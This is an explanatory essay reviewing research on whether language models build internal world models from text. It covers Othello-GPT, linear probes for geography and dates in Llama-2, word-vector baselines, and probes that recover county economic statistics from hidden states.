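# Do language models learn how economies, wars and diplomacy work from text alone? The evidence

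## What it means to learn a model of the world from text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, including economic reports, histories of wars and accounts of negotiations. The trained program can explain why a central bank raises interest rates or how an alliance fell apart. Researchers disagree about how it produces such answers. It may store a great many sentences and recombine them, or training may have given it something like an internal model of economies, armies and governments, on which its answers depend. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that language technology researchers surveyed in 2022 split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

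### Next-word prediction and hidden states

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how language models are trained. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model then assigns a probability to every token that might follow. After "The cat is on the", the token "mat" should get a high probability. The model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the parameters a little to shrink the gap between the prediction and the token that came next. It repeats this over billions of steps.

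A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce its output probabilities. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer recomputes that list using information from the tokens around it. The list for "bank" therefore differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Older methods gave each word a static word vector, the same in every sentence. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state, or an activation. If a model works out anything about the situation a text describes, its hidden states should contain a trace of that work.

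### What counts as a world model

A system has a world model in the fullest sense if it internally represents the state of some part of the world and how that state changes, and uses that representation to produce its answers. Many definitions require less. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions for later work. They insist on looking inside the network, because a look-up table of move sequences could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly and they think it would be unhelpful to call that a model of the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead uses behaviour, postulating a set of states and testing how a system adapts to new tasks. For Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, a world model captures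 the process that generated the data. They say whether networks can learn one is an open problem.

Mitchell describes a scale of models from Jacob Andreas of MIT, using the solar system as the example. The weakest is a look-up table of memorised answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. Mitchell finds map-like structure in language models and some that resembles an orrery, but not much evidence of detailed causal simulation. This matters because most questions of economic or military policy require such simulation, for example what employment would have been if the central bank had held rates.

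Arguments about language models often run together four claims of rising strength. Unemployment in an American county will serve as the example.

1. The model recalls facts. Asked for the county's unemployment rate, it gives the right figure from its trained weights, with no document in the prompt. A look-up table could do the same.
2. The property is decodable. A simple formula recovers the rate from the hidden state that the county's name produces.
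3. The model uses the representation. If a researcher alters the hidden state so that it encodes a higher rate, the model's answers about the county shift to match.
4. The representation follows the mechanism. It changes as the labour market would change after, say, a factory closure, and so the answers stay right in conditions that no training text describes.

A study can establish any one of these and leave the next wide open.

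### Probes and interventions

The usual tool for the claim of decodability is the linear probe, a simple linear model trained to predict a property from hidden states. Suppose a researcher has the true unemployment rates of a thousand counties. She feeds each county's name to the language model, records the hidden state *h* at one layer, and fits

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

where ŷ is the predicted rate, *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, adds up the results and adds the constant. To choose *w* and *b*, the fitting procedure minimises

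$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum on the left measures how far the predictions miss the true rates. The term on the right, the ridge penalty, discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so without a penalty a probe could match a thousand counties by chance. Researchers therefore judge the probe by its predictions for counties they left out of the fitting. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true rates that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If the target is a category, such as the colour of a game piece, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities.

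A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe is separate from the model, so its success establishes a correlation between hidden states and a property, but not how the model reaches its predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a hypothetical hidden state split into two halves, only one of which feeds into later layers. A probe on the other half could be perfectly accurate even though that half has no effect on the output.

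A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech in an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Or the information may already be in the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that simple counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough linear picture of geography and social structure. They therefore consider a world model "learned" only if an equally simple probe on the raw input fails to find it. An easy partial safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results.

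For these reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses that other experiments must confirm. The standard follow-up is an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the model's hidden states to see whether its output changes as predicted. Researchers call an intervention steering when they use it to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

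### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment to go through all these steps used a tiny network trained on a board game. It is several years old and predates current models, but it is still the clearest worked example. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, each written as one of 60 arbitrary tokens. The lists included no description of the board, such as the fact that C4 lies next to B4, and no disc colours. The network was trained only to predict the next move, and the moves were chosen at random from the legal ones.

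After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent before training. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed a quarter of all possible games from the training set by excluding every game that began with a particular one of the four possible openings.

The team also trained probes to recover the contents of each square of the board from the network's hidden states. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network.

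The researchers then intervened by choosing one square in a position and adjusting the hidden states from the fourth layer onward until the probe detected a different disc there, leaving the list of moves unchanged. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the hidden states alone. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06. So the network uses its internal board to predict moves, even in positions unlike any in training. This is some evidence even for the claim about mechanism, but it is narrow because the rules of Othello never change.

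A year later Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The probes had been trained to classify each disc as black or white, but the network, which predicts moves for both players in turn, encodes discs as "mine" or "yours". With those labels a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Editing the network's internal board also became easier. Adding a single vector at each layer to flip a disc brought the errors down to 0.10 per position. When a probe for an economist's categories fails, it may likewise only mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

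The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network also uses shortcuts. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer version of the network, but according to the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), shallow versions do not use this information to predict moves. Larger networks also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

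*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applied the method to records of human play, training networks to predict 16 million online chess games one character at a time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, against 75 per cent for an untrained network. When Karvonen erased a piece from the hidden states, 92 per cent of the network's next moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41 per cent without the edit, although the edit also blurred the positions of other pieces. More suggestively, the network had learned to represent the players' skill, which the moves do not state. A probe could tell weak players from strong ones with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.3 per cent for the untrained network. Adding a vector for high skill to the network's activations raised its win rate against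 a chess program from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began from scrambled positions.

### Can form alone yield meaning?

These experiments bear on an argument that many sceptics start from. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. By form they mean the observable marks of language, and by meaning they mean the relation between those marks and what people intend to communicate with them. They illustrate the argument with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns well enough to send plausible replies. Then one islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot understand the message because it has never encountered a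 coconut or a catapult.

Much like the octopus, Othello-GPT received only marks, yet it developed an internal representation of the board that governs its predictions. I think this refutes one common sceptical view, that training on form can produce only surface correlations. It does not refute Bender and Koller's own argument, because moves in a random game express no intention, and representing a board is not the same as grasping what someone meant. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) traces the disagreement to what can connect a representation to the world. The octopus example is most persuasive if only causal contact can do this, but some philosophers reply that a match in structure can too. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), text-only models lack meaning if meaning is reference to things,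 but their representations may have it if meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense.

For economies and wars the dispute over meaning can largely be set aside.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, separates the question of whether a language model understands human language from the question of whether that gives it a wider understanding of the world. The two questions need different evidence, because a system could track prices or troop movements reliably and still fail philosophers' tests for knowing what the word "price" means.

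### Why economies, wars and diplomacy are harder

In Othello, a short program can compute the contents of all 64 squares from the list of moves, so the researchers always knew what their probes should find. There is no comparably complete record of an economy, a war or a negotiation. Official economic statistics are estimates of a few chosen quantities, and much of the state of a war or negotiation is secret. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will ever find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. They expect general-purpose systems to have, at most, local models that operate only for some kinds of input.

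Economies, wars and diplomacy also lack agreed rules like those of Othello. When researchers edit Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, they can use the rules to work out which moves it should then predict. If they edit a language model's hidden state to raise a country's inflation, economists may disagree about what the model should then predict for employment, which leaves no agreed answer to check the result against. Another problem is that newspapers and databases print unemployment rates and casualty figures outright, whereas Othello transcripts never mention the colour of a disc. A correct answer or a successful probe may therefore reflect only recall.

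People who write about wars and diplomacy also have interests in them. A defence ministry's account of a battle is partly an attempt to win it, so it is a less faithful record than a list of legal moves in a game. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Andreas that next-word prediction should favour a representation of whatever produced the text, including the writer's beliefs and intentions. Karvonen's chess networks, which estimate player skill, fit that argument. But a model that has learned to imitate two governments' communiqués about a border clash may represent the governments very well and the clash itself poorly.

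## Places and dates in hidden states, and how much word statistics explain

Places and dates are a good first test outside board games because researchers can check every answer. The location of Lagos and the date of Charles Darwin's death are settled, whereas economists argue about the state of an economy. Most of the evidence on places and dates comes from linear probes on models' hidden states and a few interventions.

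### A map and a timeline from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) set the pattern for this work in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, where they took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map of the world from a language model. They assembled six datasets. Three list places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three list historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. The world set has 39,585 entries, including Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and the historical figures set has 37,539. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any world place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, because it may not have appeared in a model's training text.

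Gurnee and Tegmark used three versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They fed each name to the model, saved the hidden state at the name's last token and fitted a linear probe with a ridge penalty at every layer. On names left out of the fitting, the probes for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for world coordinates, 0.86 for places in the United States, 0.84 for year of death and 0.75 for headline dates. The R² for places in New York City was only 0.36, which they had expected because most of the city's schools, churches and housing projects are obscure.

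Larger models did better, and accuracy rose through the first half of the layers before levelling off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely helped. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt also made little difference, so the information seems to be present even without such a request. Putting ten random tokens before the name did lower the scores. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They conjectured that these ingredients contribute to a fuller causal model, but said they had not shown this.

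### Coordinates or country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark also saw how their own result could mislead. Suppose the hidden state contains no map at all, only a separate marker for each country. A probe could still produce good latitudes by computing

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \bar{y}_c \, m_c$$

where *m*₍c₎ is 1 if the model marks the place as belonging to country *c* and 0 otherwise, and ȳ₍c₎ is that country's average latitude. Every French town would land in the middle of France. The geography would then sit in the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted to the true coordinates, while the model itself held only a list of memberships.

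To test for this, they trained new probes on data that left out one country, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. They measured proximity error, which is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to a given place's true location than that place's own prediction is. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the country raised the error on world places from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

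In plots of the missing countries, most were in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own geography, which the probe must convert into latitude and longitude. They also conceded that a hierarchy of markers for regions larger than a country might produce the same pattern.

### The same probes on static word vectors

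Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used the same data to test a simpler explanation, that a probe might succeed on word associations alone. Texts about places in the same region share vocabulary about language, weather and institutions, and biographers describe people of the same era in similar words. He replaced the hidden states for the world places and historical figures with static word vectors from three older systems, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name and its word order was lost.

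Researchers had read city coordinates, and even GDP, from word vectors years earlier. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that this work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not try word vectors on their own, much larger datasets, but Barenholtz did, and the averaged vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. His probes on Llama-2-7B reproduced the published results, with an R² of about 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

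The gap is large, and Barenholtz investigated what accounts for it. One weakness of averaged word vectors is that they can't distinguish between places or people with the same name. The French capital and the town in Texas are both called "Paris", so they have the same vector, and so do all historical figures called John Smith. He therefore turned to Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector computed from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the roughly 6,000 places and 4,700 historical figures in the test data that have such a vector. Paired numbers are for latitude and longitude, in that order.

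| Representation | R², coordinates | Correlation within countries | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
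| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Given the right entity, fixed entity vectors achieve practically the same R² on coordinates as Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, and come within the margin of error of Llama-2-7B on year of death. Llama-2 is clearly more precise on coordinates, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Pythia's median error is also half that of the entity vectors, so R² can reveal little about precision. R² depends on squared errors, and Pythia's few very bad misses offset its many good guesses.

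The comparison favors the entity vectors in two ways. Each vector is already tied to a specific place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to work out the identity from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of most of the names. Barenholtz accepts both points and calls the entity vectors an existence proof. They show that a probe can perform this well using associations alone, but not whether Llama-2 works the same way.

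Llama-2's layers clearly contribute to its score. Averaging its input vectors over all the tokens of a name, before any layer has combined them, gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static vectors. When Barenholtz compressed Llama-2's hidden states to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, R² fell by no more than 0.02, so the model's advantage does not come merely from having longer vectors.

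He looked for ordinary words whose similarity to a place name tracks its longitude, to see what a probe on word vectors could be using. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to "purdue" and "ucla", both American universities. When he removed the part of the vectors that country names span, R² for latitude fell by 0.095, about three times as much as when he removed the part spanned by random words of similar frequency. Removing the part spanned by economic terms lowered R² no more than the random words did.

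### How a high R² can hide poor ordering

Someone who knows only which country a place is in can score extremely well at guessing its latitude. Suppose the average French place in the data lies at 47 degrees north. Guessing 47 for both Lille (50.6) and Marseille (43.3) misses each by less than four degrees. Latitudes in the whole set span more than a hundred degrees, so errors of that size barely lower the score, even though the guesser can't tell which city is further north.

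The arithmetic follows from splitting the total variation into a part between countries and a part within them:

$$\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 = \sum_c n_c(\bar{y}_c - \bar{y})^2 + \sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (y_i - \bar{y}_c)^2$$

Here *n*₍c₎ is the number of places in country *c*. Predicting the country's average for every place captures all of the first term on the right and none of the second. In these data the first term makes up 96 per cent of the variation in latitude and 97 per cent in longitude. Barenholtz tested a predictor that was given each place's true country and predicted that country's average. It scored 0.96, well above Llama-2-7B's 0.88. For year of death, a predictor given the right century scores even higher, at 1.00 to two decimals.

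He then measured ordering within countries by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating the remainders. On the full test set, Llama-2's correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe's was 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, nothing he tried got above 0.14. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, which discards its ordering within countries, raised its R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93. Llama-2's errors therefore come largely from getting the country wrong, and it beats word vectors largely because it gets the country right more often.

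Another of Barenholtz's results, however, shows that Llama-2-7B holds a fair amount of information about where places lie inside a country, and that averaged word vectors account for only a small part of it. He removed from the model's hidden states everything that a linear formula could predict from the country label, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe had probably fitted mainly the huge differences between countries, and small errors in those had hidden the finer differences within them. When he also removed what GloVe's vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. He ran this test only on the two language models, so the entity vectors might contain some of the same information.

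The American data suggest the same thing. Barenholtz did not reanalyse them, but all the places are in one country, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2-7B still reached an R² of 0.80. The probes could be using the state here as they use the country on the world map, and some of the names include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". But when a whole state was left out of the probe's training data, the proximity error for this model rose only from 0.144 to 0.192, which is hard to explain by state labels alone.

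Barenholtz also tested larger gaps, leaving out each of five continents in turn. Every representation then predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than their average would have. R² for Llama-2 was -0.22 for latitude and -0.64 for longitude. With the Americas missing, its median error in longitude was 152 degrees, nearly the opposite side of the globe. In that case a linear probe has to extend a scale fitted on Africa, Asia, Europe and Oceania to longitudes it has hardly seen, which is difficult even if the model has a good map, since the map might be in an unusual projection. Still, success on randomly chosen places is weak evidence that a probe will work in regions it has never seen.

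The language models kept a small advantage in predicting years. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods, with roughly the same number of people in each, and left out each period in turn. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors he tried scored below zero. Leaving out a century had barely affected Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, but a probe can easily interpolate across one century from the years on either side. Four of Barenholtz's periods last about two centuries each, and the earliest covers two thousand years.

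### Why word counts contain maps and timelines

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why counts of neighbouring words contain information about geography. It starts from the observation that writers mention two months, years or places together more often the closer they are to each other.

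The derivation begins with how word-vector algorithms work. Let *P*₍ij₎ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and let *P*₍i₎ and *P*₍j₎ be their overall frequencies. Algorithms such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose products with one another approximate

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

This number is positive if the two words meet more often than chance would have it. Karkada and colleagues then assume that for words on a common scale, such as the months, the excess depends only on the distance between their positions *x*:

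$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(|x_i - x_j|)$$

On this assumption, January and March appear together as often, relative to their individual frequencies, as June and August, which are also two months apart. The researchers checked this against Wikipedia and found that it holds well for months and years. The excess of co-occurrences over what chance would predict shrinks roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

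The rest is standard mathematics. If only the distance matters, each row of the table *M* for the months is the row above it shifted along by one. Tables of this kind always break down into sine and cosine waves. Placing the year on a cycle that runs from -1 to 1, the vector for a month at position *x* therefore has, up to a common factor, the components

$$\big(a_1\cos \pi x,\; a_1\sin \pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\; \dots\big), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

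where σ measures how slowly the excess fades with distance. The sizes *a*₍n₎ shrink as *n* grows. With σ equal to 1, for example, the second wave is about half as large as the first. The slowest wave dominates, and its sine and cosine together trace a circle with the months in calendar order. Historical years do not wrap round, so they lie along an open curve instead, with the faster waves adding ripples.

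This also explains why linear probes work. Adding up enough waves in the right proportions gives an approximately straight line, so a weighted sum of the vector's components can recover the year. When a probe uses *r* components, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/*r* for a one-dimensional scale such as time, and 1/√*r* for a two-dimensional one such as a map. A probe can therefore read a date from vectors that encode only which words occur together.

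Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. The months form a circle in both, and the years form the predicted curve. For American states, a calculation that uses only the distances between them roughly reproduces the main patterns. Gemma's hidden states also reflect how it splits text into tokens, which is unrelated to time or place. It splits years into digits, so its hidden states for 1735 and 1835 resemble each other, and its strongest pattern across the American states reflects whether a name has two tokens.

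The months still form a circle when the researchers set all co-occurrences between month names to the level of chance. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", vary with the season, and how often each month appears near them is enough to put the months back in order. Adding just ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough, whereas adding number words did not work. In the accompanying theory, the time of year is a hidden variable that shifts the frequency of much of the vocabulary at once. This complicates the contrast between word statistics and a model of the world. The statistics have this pattern because the world has seasons, so a system that compresses them well ends up with an arrangement that matches the calendar.

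The match depends on what people write about. In the Wikipedia vectors, the otherwise smooth curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrences no longer depend only on how far apart the years are. The distortion is mild, and Karkada and colleagues report it only for word vectors, so it may be weaker or stronger in a large language model. Other heavily covered periods, such as financial crises, could have a similar effect.

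### Whether models use the information

Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. He says that Llama-2's advantage could come from richer associations or from something different in kind, and that his comparisons cannot fully separate the two. His control also cannot test the effects of interventions, since a static word vector has no behaviour to change. Philosophers who ground representation in structural similarity put much weight on such effects. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that structural similarities are easy to find, and that one counts as a representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success. A match with geography could also be a by-product of a match with something else that explains the model's success, and word associations are an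 obvious candidate.

Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. In Llama-2-7B, they fixed one neuron that tracks release dates at a range of values while the model completed a sentence saying that a given work "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). They also switched off neurons that track location. Switching off one of these hurt the model's predictions most where the text was about to give a climate code, and switching off another hurt them most where the next word was "Europe". These tests covered single neurons and few examples, but the model does seem to use those neurons.

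Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, fitted probes for city coordinates in two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They then adjusted a city's hidden state step by step to move the probe's predicted location towards or away from the city's true location. After each adjustment, they asked GPT-Neo to name the city's country. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero after eighty steps away from the true location. Eighty steps towards it raised accuracy by only 0.0018, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model already doing about as well as it could.

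The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because pushing a hidden state far in almost any direction that matters may spoil the output, whether or not the model was using coordinates. Chen and colleagues did find that random changes had no effect in a related test, where a separate classifier predicted the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. In a more informative part of that test, they moved Tokyo's hidden state towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. If the model located countries by coordinates, the classifier should then have predicted Argentina. Its scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the prediction.

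*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cleaner success with a simpler kind of space, using statements that one object is above another or to its left. The researchers used probes to isolate three dimensions of the hidden states that encode these positions, then added a vector along one of them just before the model answered. This steering worked in 74.3 per cent of cases. The positions come from the prompt, however, so the result concerns tracking a described scene rather than knowledge of geography.

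The evidence that language models use their information about places and dates is real but patchy. None of these experiments is as convincing as the one on Othello-GPT, where the edited network's predictions fitted the altered board almost perfectly. Barenholtz suggests also testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and neighbouring words suggest. For example, a probe that relied on association with Spanish words would tend to place a Philippine town with a Spanish name in Spain or Latin America.

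### Newer models

Barenholtz's figures don't establish a limit for current models. The largest model in his comparison was Llama-2-7B, which is small and old by 2026 standards. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose with model size, and Barenholtz says larger models may encode more than coarse sorting or do better on held-out continents.

Two other studies from 2026 look beyond Llama-2, with different methods. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a whole text into one vector. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, then ranked the remaining texts along it. This put American presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 into a meaningful chronological order. For news articles, they also built axes from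 randomly chosen texts as a check against chance. That check does not address Barenholtz's objection, because speeches from neighbouring years mention the same people, wars and laws.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested the behaviour of more recent models, GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They gave each model a point in Los Angeles or London, asked it to describe the location, and compared the description with the text of Airbnb listings. Without further training, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 did worse than descriptions drawn at random from the listings, and Gemma 4 did only slightly better. Differences in style may explain some of this, since the score rewards similar wording. They then trained the models on listings from some districts and withheld others. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best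 at reproducing descriptions of places they had seen, but in the withheld districts they did worse than models that received the location as a continuous numerical code, in which nearby points have similar values.

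## County and company statistics in hidden states

Economic statistics are a harder test than the location of Lagos, which never changes and appears in thousands of texts. The statistics change every year, and most describe places that few people write about. A language model's training text probably includes a good deal about Orange County, California, but not the share of its mortgages in arrears. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England tested whether a model's hidden states contain usable estimates of such figures, and whether these are more accurate than the model's written answers.

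Estimates from a model's hidden states are usually more accurate than its written answers, sometimes by a wide margin. Buckmann and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model may have a general picture of a county that can be used to estimate a figure it never read. Developers also train models not to make up facts, which may make them guess less often.

### From a county's name to an estimate

The main dataset covers 3,142 American counties, with nine statistics for each. Three others cover 374 districts in the United Kingdom, 401 in Germany and 244 regions of the European Union. All the regional figures are for 2019. A fifth dataset has nine financial measures for 1,986 American listed companies at the end of 2022.

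For every place and statistic, the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence of the form "The {variable} in {region} in {year} was". Most of their results come from Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. To get the text answer, they let the model finish the sentence and extracted the number. To get the hidden-state estimate, they fitted a linear probe with a ridge penalty to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any number. They used layer 25 of the model's 32 because it gave the best results, though most of the other layers they tried came close.

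The regional probes were tested on groups of places left out of their training data. US counties were grouped by state, so all of a state's counties were either in the training data or in the test data. The groups were 12 regions in the United Kingdom, 38 government districts in Germany and whole countries in the European Union. Companies were not grouped this way, so a probe tested on one bank may well have been trained on others.

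The researchers scored both methods by rank correlation, which measures how well the estimates order the places. A score of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation and -1 means the exact reverse. They discarded plainly impossible text answers, such as an unemployment rate above 50 per cent, and tested both methods on the remaining places. This filtering, if anything, helps the text answers.

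### Familiar and unfamiliar statistics

The table gives a selection of the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Data | Statistic | Text answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | Population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| US counties | Unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| US counties | Personal income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| US counties | GDP per person | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| US counties | Mortgages 90 or more days late | 0.41 | 0.71 |
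| US counties | Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| UK districts | Population | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| EU regions | Unemployment rate | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| EU regions | Disposable household income | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| EU regions | Burglaries per 100,000 people | -0.43 | 0.62 |
| German districts | Government employees per 1,000 people | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| German districts | Investment per employee | -0.05 | 0.17 |
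| US companies | Total assets | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| US companies | Cost-to-revenue ratio | -0.03 | 0.61 |
| US companies | Price-to-book ratio | 0.39 | 0.28 |

On familiar statistics such as population, the model's text answers are as accurate as the probe's estimates or slightly more accurate. For many counties, especially large ones, the model writes the exact population, which the probe never does. The obvious explanation is that the model is recalling these figures, since almost any article about a county gives its population.

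The probe's advantage grows as the statistic becomes more obscure. Llama's text answers about the number of businesses in a county are almost unrelated to the true numbers, but the probe, a weighted sum of the model's hidden state, orders the counties fairly well. For burglaries in European regions, the text answers tend to reverse the true order. However, the probe does badly on investment per employee in Germany, and it does worse than the text answers on companies' price-to-book ratios, which compare a firm's market value with the value of its net assets.

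### How rounded answers lose the order

Buckmann and colleagues plotted the text answers against the official figures. For most statistics, the answers fell on a few distinct values, while the probe's estimates were spread out more smoothly. The following example shows how this affects the scores, using invented figures for late mortgages in five invented counties.

| Invented county | True rate, % | Text answer, % | Probe's estimate, % |
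|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| D | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| E | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

If no two estimates are equal, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of counties and *d*₍i₎ is the difference between a county's true rank and its predicted rank. The probe swaps A and B and gets the rest in order. Two counties are therefore one rank out, the sum of squares is 2, and the score is 1 - 12/120, or 0.90. The text answers put four of the five counties level. Tied counties share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the correlation between the two sets of ranks then comes to only 0.35.

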